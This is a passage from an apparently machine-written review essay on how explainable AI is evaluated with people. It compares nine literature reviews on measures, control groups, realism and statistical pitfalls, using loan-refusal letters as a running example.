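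The finding needs to be replicated with more participants. No group answered the LSAT questions without the AI, so the study can't establish complementary performance. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from the AI's mistakes, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake.

### Laboratory tasks and real work

Most of this evidence comes from people with no training for the task and no stake in its outcome. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 used lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Around half listed participants' lack of relevant expertise or interest in the outcome as a limitation. Professionals might make better use of explanations, since they know what a sound reason looks like in their field.

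The best support for this comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), the source of the circuit-board heatmaps mentioned earlier. Factory inspectors who saw the heatmaps were more accurate than inspectors who had the same AI without them. In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-ray images. Those with heatmaps were significantly more precise, meaning that a larger share of the lesions they reported were real. The researchers turned to precision after noticing how cautious the radiologists were, so that result is weaker evidence than a test of their preregistered hypotheses.

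Expertise may not improve people's performance with AI. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors averaged 71.2 per cent across all versions of the task, compared with 74.7 per cent for the other participants (p = 0.024), mainly because the tutors overruled the AI more often when it was right. Both groups would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's answers, 80 per cent of which were correct. Without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the other participants, so training in tutoring may not have made them experts at this particular judgement.

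The same study shows that a raw overreliance figure can mislead, because it can include errors people would have made without the AI. The study counted every wrong judgement on cases the AI got wrong as overreliance. By that measure, the tutors' overreliance was 66.0 per cent with the AI's answer alone and 75.0 per cent with written reasons, but they also misjudged 51.6 per cent of such cases without the AI.

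The inspectors and radiologists differed from the tutors in their task as well as their profession. A heatmap shows an inspector where to look, and the inspector can then see whether the board has a fault there. A tutor who reads why the AI classified a sentence as effective praise has only another opinion to weigh. The gains in the factory may therefore have come as much from a task whose answers people could check as from the inspectors' experience, and no experiment described here has varied the two separately.

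## What the major reviews recommend, and where they disagree

At least nine reviews cover research on explainable AI. Several conclude that researchers test explanations with users too rarely or too carelessly, but they give conflicting advice on what to measure and how.

Two of the more recent reviews focus on what users see. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, analysed 121 user studies of systems such as search engines and recommenders. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, examined the screens and other interfaces that present explanations. Nauta and colleagues (2023) defined twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness and completeness. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked what makes an explanation meaningful to users, and Naveed and colleagues (2024) looked for good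 practices and pitfalls in empirical studies.

| Review | Papers | What the reviewers coded | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni and colleagues | 226, gathered in three rounds from computing conferences, journals and preprints | Design goals, user groups and measures | Match measures to goals, and test the algorithm before the interface and the outcome |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | Twelve properties of explanations | Replace anecdotes with measurements |
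| Rong and colleagues | 97 from five years of nine AI and human-computer interaction venues | Measures, study designs and effects | Include a group without explanations, and measure both opinions and behaviour |
| Jenia Kim and colleagues | 73 user studies | What makes explanations meaningful | Judge an explanation's quality separately from its effect on the user's experience |
| Sidra Naveed and colleagues | A scoping review, which maps a field | Aims, procedures and measures | Distinguish high-stakes scenarios from simple illustrations |
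| Mangold and colleagues | 65 from two databases, 2016 to 2023 | Types of system and explanation, and measures | Use validated questionnaires, and evaluate the explanation as well as the system |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 from eight databases, up to early 2024 | Definitions, interfaces and measures | Define explainability first, then choose the design and measures to fit |
| Cappuccio and colleagues | 146 from three databases, 2013 to 2024 | Users, algorithms, interfaces and study methods | Let users control the explanation and its level of detail |
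| Hughes and colleagues | 35, containing 330 design principles | 43 categories of principle | Design with users, through interaction suited to the context |

Much of the design advice comes from the people who built the systems. In Cappuccio and colleagues' review, 80 papers present both an interface and guidelines for designing others, and ten present only a framework. Common recommendations are to let users ask what-if questions, offer both an overview and details, and adapt the explanation to the user's expertise. A team that has built an interactive interface is likely to recommend interactivity, even if a simple page would have worked as well. The recommendation has some support from user studies, as Rong and colleagues found that interactivity improved trust, understanding and usability. But extra controls could burden an applicant who only wants to know how to qualify.

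### Computed metrics or people

Researchers can test faithfulness by computer, for example by removing the features that an explanation lists as important. Mohseni and colleagues report Bernease Herman's argument for this approach, which is that people prefer simple explanations, so researchers who rely on human ratings may end up with persuasive explanations rather than transparent systems. Suppose a lender tested two letters explaining a loan refusal, one that correctly listed four factors and one that wrongly gave a missed payment as the only reason. Applicants might prefer the second, and no questionnaire would reveal that it was false.

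By contrast, Rong and colleagues object that computed metrics are hard to compare and may not reflect what people want. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, in that somebody has to confirm that it arrived and that the receiver understood it. A table of 240 income cut-offs might reproduce the loan formula closely, but few applicants could use it.

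Faithfulness and understanding are different properties, so a lender needs to test both, and the computed test of faithfulness should come first. Rong and colleagues found that most experiments with people had not thoroughly checked whether the explanations were faithful, and warned that such experiments may measure only a placebo effect. Mohseni and colleagues likewise put the algorithm at the centre of a three-layer framework, surrounded by the interface and then by the goals of the whole system. Testing starts with the algorithm because an error there would distort the results of every later test.

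Tests with people can also reveal faults that earlier checks missed. In their fake-news project, Mohseni and colleagues inspected the model's explanations and removed mislabelled and irrelevant articles from the data. They discovered only after studying users' mental models that the data also contained unequal numbers of true and fake stories, which made the model more confident about fake news than about true news.

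Some computed metrics still depend on human judgement, because they measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the words or parts of a picture that people have marked as relevant. Mohseni and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues suggesting that models answering questions about pictures do not attend to the same regions as people. An explanation could therefore match the human marks perfectly and still misdescribe the model.

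A cheaper compromise is to simulate the user. Rong and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues that measures how much an explanation helps a program with tasks such as predicting a model's output. When people did much better with one type of explanation than another, the simulation also showed a gap. The method could help a lender discard uninformative explanations early, but it can't show whether a worried applicant would misread the rest.

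### Opinions or behaviour

Rong and colleagues recommend measuring both people's opinions and their behaviour, because opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. Mangold and colleagues also favour combining the two, but they put more emphasis on one opinion, whether people intend to use the system. In the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people adopt new tools, this intention directly predicts use. Fewer than a quarter of the studies Mangold and colleagues reviewed asked about it.

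Intention to use is a sensible measure for a fitness app, which people can delete. It means little for a refused loan applicant, who can't choose whether the lender uses its model, or for a loan officer whose employer requires them to use it. Once a system is in service, records of actual use are better evidence than stated intentions.

Zhang and colleagues counted 126 measurements of explanations in the studies they reviewed, and 13 of these recorded behaviour, such as clicking on an explanation or spending time on it. Such records don't show whether the person understood the explanation. An applicant who spends five minutes on a letter may be learning a great deal or may be completely lost, and the lender has to ask questions that have right answers to tell which.

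Researchers sometimes need to measure users' opinions, but they may disagree about which opinion counts as success, most clearly when they study perceived fairness. According to Rong and colleagues, several studies treated a rise in perceived fairness as a good result, while Dodge and colleagues treated a fall as good, because an explanation should expose an unfair model. For example, if a lender's formula deducted a point from every applicant from one district, an accurate explanation ought to make applicants rate it as less fair. Schoeffer and Kühl therefore proposed measuring whether people's fairness ratings rise for fair models and fall for unfair ones. This seems the best use of opinions, but researchers must first establish whether the model is fair.

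### The explanation or the whole system

Only 26 of the 65 studies in Mangold and colleagues' review measured whether the explanation itself was useful or satisfying. The reviewers want every study to do this. Otherwise, users might like a system and perform well with it even though they don't understand how it works, and researchers would not notice that the explanation was redundant.

The choice affects what a review finds. Cappuccio and colleagues found that researchers measured trust more often than any other quality, in 33 studies. Zhang and colleagues found only four measurements of trust among their 126, because they counted trust in the explanation but not trust in the system. Their most common measures were the explanation's usefulness and its accuracy, with 14 each. "Understanding" is ambiguous in the same way, since an applicant may understand every word of a letter and still misunderstand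 how the lender decides.

The argument for testing the whole system is that users want to do their task well, not just receive an explanation. A loan officer, for example, needs to make good decisions, so even a very clear explanation is of little use if it doesn't change those decisions.

A control group largely resolves the dispute, because it shows how much the explanation contributes to the whole system's results. Rong and colleagues insist on a group that gets no explanations. A study that only compares different explanations will rank one of them best even if none of them helps. Mohseni and colleagues mention a stricter comparison, with placebic explanations.

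A lender could compare its explanation letter with both no explanation and an empty one. Suppose 50 per cent of applicants choose a next step that would work with no explanation, 58 per cent with an empty one and 60 per cent with the real one. The real letter seems to add ten percentage points compared with no explanation, but eight of those come from receiving any letter at all, perhaps because it encourages people to think about the question longer.

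### Every dimension or only those the goal calls for

Mangold and colleagues recommend a "holistic" evaluation that covers users' feelings towards the system, understanding, characteristics and behaviour, as well as usability, the clarity of the model's decisions and the explanation. A broad evaluation can catch side effects, such as loan officers trusting the model more and therefore accepting more of its mistakes.

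Mohseni et al. and Zhang et al. instead start from the explanation's purpose. Zhang et al. ask designers to state where and why an explanation is needed, who it is for, what it should contain and what it should do for the user. These answers then determine what to measure. For example, a lender that wants to help applicants qualify next year would test whether they can pick a change that would help them qualify, and would not have to measure whether they enjoy using the website.

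Measuring everything also has a statistical cost. If an explanation has no effect at all, the chance that at least one of k independent measures will still give a significant result is:

1 − 0.95^k

Mangold and colleagues' scheme contains 15 outcome measures and four user characteristics. Testing all 15 outcomes at the usual threshold of 0.05 would give a 54 per cent chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. The actual chance would usually be lower because many of the measures overlap. The Bonferroni correction, which Rong and colleagues found in some studies, reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 15 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0033, and a study would need about 114 people per group instead of 63 to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

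The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since Mangold and colleagues also say that measures must fit the research question. A reasonable plan is to choose one main outcome for each goal and add a few measures of foreseeable harm, such as users accepting wrong advice. Rong and colleagues recommend registering the hypotheses and measures before collecting data, so that researchers can't later present whichever of the 15 results looks best as their main finding.

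### Standard instruments or measures fitted to the context

Most questionnaires in this field have not been validated, and Mangold et al. and Zhang et al. both call for standard ones that would let readers compare studies. Evaluations without them can be very poor. Suh et al. found many papers that simply asked people whether a method was explainable, yes or no. Others compared a new explanation with an obviously worse one that might have grammatical errors or faulty logic.

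However, a standard questionnaire can't include questions specific to one application, such as whether a loan applicant knows that an income of 60 would not be enough. Rong and colleagues therefore allow measures taken from the application, such as the percentage of chess games that people win with an AI's help. These measures are directly relevant to the application's users, but researchers can't compare a chess win rate with the results of a study on loans.

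Existing scales may also measure the wrong thing. Mangold and colleagues suggest using parts of the User Experience Questionnaire to measure the usefulness of explanations, but note that its developers intended it for entire products. Zhang and colleagues present the System Causability Scale as a model of standardisation and classify it as a measure of an explanation's inherent quality. But they also say that it was developed from a usability scale and combines how well people understand causes with how easily they can use the interface. Scores from two studies that used it would be comparable, but a low score could result from either a confusing explanation or an awkward interface.

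Standard scales are therefore most useful for measuring attitudes, such as satisfaction, which people hold towards many systems. Tests of understanding must be specific to each model, but researchers can still standardise the kinds of question they ask. For example, they could always ask participants to predict an output, name a change that would alter it and identify a feature that the model ignores. Publishing all the questions would let others judge whether they were fair.

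### Simplified or real tasks

Rong and colleagues recommend that simplified tasks stay close to the intended application and that participants resemble the eventual users. For example, they say a study of loan explanations for bank customers should not recruit only computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work.

Small differences in realism can change a study's results. Rong and colleagues describe a study in which Colley and colleagues tested displays that show what a self-driving car has recognised. The displays increased trust during a simulation, but not when people watched footage of real traffic. People's preferences between explanations also reversed when Buçinca and colleagues changed the task from predicting an AI's answer to making a decision.

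Simplified tasks are useful because they let researchers know the right answer, plant errors and recruit enough people to detect modest effects. A lender, for example, can't ethically send false explanations to real applicants to test whether they notice. Sidra Naveed and colleagues' distinction between high-stakes and illustrative scenarios doesn't remove this difficulty, because an online volunteer who imagines being refused a mortgage has no real loan at stake.

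Mohseni and colleagues suggest moving from small interview studies to larger studies with numerical measures as the design matures. They also recommend measuring people repeatedly. In a study they cite by Holliday and colleagues, users' trust held up better over time when the system gave explanations than when it didn't. In another, by Nourani and colleagues, people's early experience of good or bad outputs affected their later performance and their confidence that they understood the system. A single short session would miss both effects. For the lender, a sensible order would be interviews with a few applicants, then a large experiment with invented cases, and then a trial of two truthful letters with real applicants, who would be followed up when they next apply.

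### What a count of positive results can show

Rong and colleagues also concluded from the user studies that explanations improve people's feeling of understanding, have unclear effects on trust and usability, and are not good at convincing people that a model is fair. The table counts the papers they listed as comparing explanations with no explanations. Some papers reported both kinds of result, so they appear in both columns.

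| Outcome | Papers with positive effects | Papers with null, mixed or negative effects | Papers in both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Measured understanding | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Felt understanding | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Usability | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Joint performance of person and AI | 9 | 3 | 1 |

These counts are weak evidence about whether explanations work. The middle column combines studies in which explanations did harm with studies that were too small to detect a benefit. With 30 people in each of two groups, a study has only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. If explanations raised trust by that much in all 18 such studies, about nine would find a significant effect. The split would be the same if explanations had a large effect in half of the settings and none in the rest. These two possibilities have very different implications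 for a designer, who can't tell them apart from the counts.

The counts also give a study of 12 people as much weight as a study of 1,200, and they do not reflect the size of each effect. Researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would inflate the left-hand column. For joint performance, the average benefit of adding explanations to AI advice was close to zero in the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, although the count is nine positive papers against three.

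Even the sorting of studies into positive and mixed results is uncertain. In one study of medical advice, explanations made people follow the AI more but did not significantly raise the trust they reported. Rong and colleagues list this study among the positive results in their text but among the mixed ones in their table.

A summary of the studies of faults in models can hide large differences in their results. In one study, people who saw explanations recognised discrimination with 88.9 per cent accuracy. In another, they found about half of the faults. In the experiments on the prices of flats, people who could see the model's weights were less able to correct its mistakes. A designer would learn more from comparing the faults and explanations in these studies than from averaging their results.

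### How many papers test with people

Reviews differ widely in their estimates of how often researchers test explanations with people. Suh and colleagues give the lowest figure from a large search, 0.7 per cent. Nauta and colleagues give about one in five, a figure cited by both Suh and colleagues and Mangold and colleagues.

| Source of the estimate | Papers in the denominator | Share tested with people |
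|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, whole search | 18,254 with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract | 0.7 per cent (128 papers) |
| Suh and colleagues, narrower set | 237 relevant papers that also mention tests or feedback involving people | 54 per cent (the same 128 papers) |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | About 20 per cent |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on explaining reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error | 32 per cent |
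| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 studies | 59 per cent |
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from a workshop in 2017 | None |

In the first two rows, the same 128 papers make up either 0.7 or 54 per cent, depending on the denominator. The larger set includes any paper in Scopus whose title or abstract contained the search terms, apart from reviews and papers not in English. Some of these papers may only make an existing method faster, or use one to study something else, so they would have little reason to recruit participants. Nauta and colleagues looked at a much smaller set of papers from leading conferences.

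The numerator is also too small, because Suh and colleagues read only the papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 200 participants" would count as untested unless it also contained a matching phrase. Papers that described their experiments only in the main text would also be missed.

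Suh and colleagues answer that even if their search had missed nine out of every ten such papers, the share would still be only 7 per cent. That is a fair illustration, but they give no evidence that the error is at most tenfold. If the share were 20 per cent, the database would contain about 3,650 such papers, and their search would have found one in 29. Reading a random sample of 400 papers in full would give a much better estimate, to within about four percentage points.

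The most useful denominator would be the papers that claim people can understand their explanations. Showing that an algorithm runs faster doesn't require volunteers, but calling a method "intuitive" is a claim about people. Of the 237 papers in the narrower set, 109 included no test with people. In some of these, the researchers argued that the method was explainable by design, and in others they compared its output with labels that people had supplied earlier.

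The user tests that did take place were not always informative. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Several relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to evaluate tools meant for professionals such as doctors or pilots. So even if a much higher percentage of papers had included user tests, that would not mean researchers had established what users understand.

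### What the reviews miss

These reviews contain little about chatbot explanations, the kind people now meet most often. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Mangold and colleagues covered papers only up to the end of 2023. Zhang and colleagues finished searching early in 2024 and acknowledge that they may have missed recent work on language models. Cappuccio and colleagues worked until December 2024, but counted 76 visual explanations, 50 in text and only six in natural language. Most of the advice therefore comes from studies of charts, highlighted words and other fixed displays, and may not apply to a chatbot's explanations of its own answers.

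AI experts, the people who build models, are also rarely studied. Mangold and colleagues found no study that tested them, while Cappuccio and colleagues found 22 papers that involved them, compared with 48 for domain experts and 38 for non-experts. The difference is partly because Mangold and colleagues required each paper to contain a term such as "user experience" or "usability testing", which a paper about engineers tracing a fault in a neural network might not use. Advice from a review of studies on lay users may therefore not apply to debugging tools.

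Zhang and colleagues' figures on expertise don't add up, so they can't settle the matter. The review reports that 22 studies specified participants' knowledge of AI, but divides them into groups of 4, 12 and 27, which total 43. Mohseni and colleagues' review has a similar discrepancy, since its three rounds of 40, 80 and 80 papers total 200 rather than 226. Neither discrepancy undermines the advice, but exact counts from these reviews are best treated with some care.

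Studies of systems in everyday use are rarer still. Zhang and colleagues examined 121 studies and identified one field experiment, in which people used a system for four days. Nearly half of the explanations they could classify (42 of 86) were static, such as a screenshot or a prepared text. Sixty-one of the studies did not report participants' ages, and only 34 reported what participants knew about AI. A lender can learn from such studies how volunteers react to an explanation on a screen, but not whether refused applicants act on the letter or get a loan the following year.

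Agreement among the reviews is also weaker support than it seems, because they draw on some of the same work. Mohseni and colleagues and Rong and colleagues both discuss the experiments on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The later reviews also searched many of the same sources. Mangold and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Cappuccio and colleagues all searched the ACM Digital Library, a major collection of computing research, so a well-known study could easily appear in all three reviews.

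The reviewers also borrow from one another. Mangold and colleagues based their design goals on those of Mohseni and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues developed their categories of measures partly from Mohseni and colleagues' categories. When these reviewers recommend matching measures to goals, they are therefore partly repeating one argument. Testing whether that advice leads to better explanations would require comparing design teams that followed it with teams that did not.
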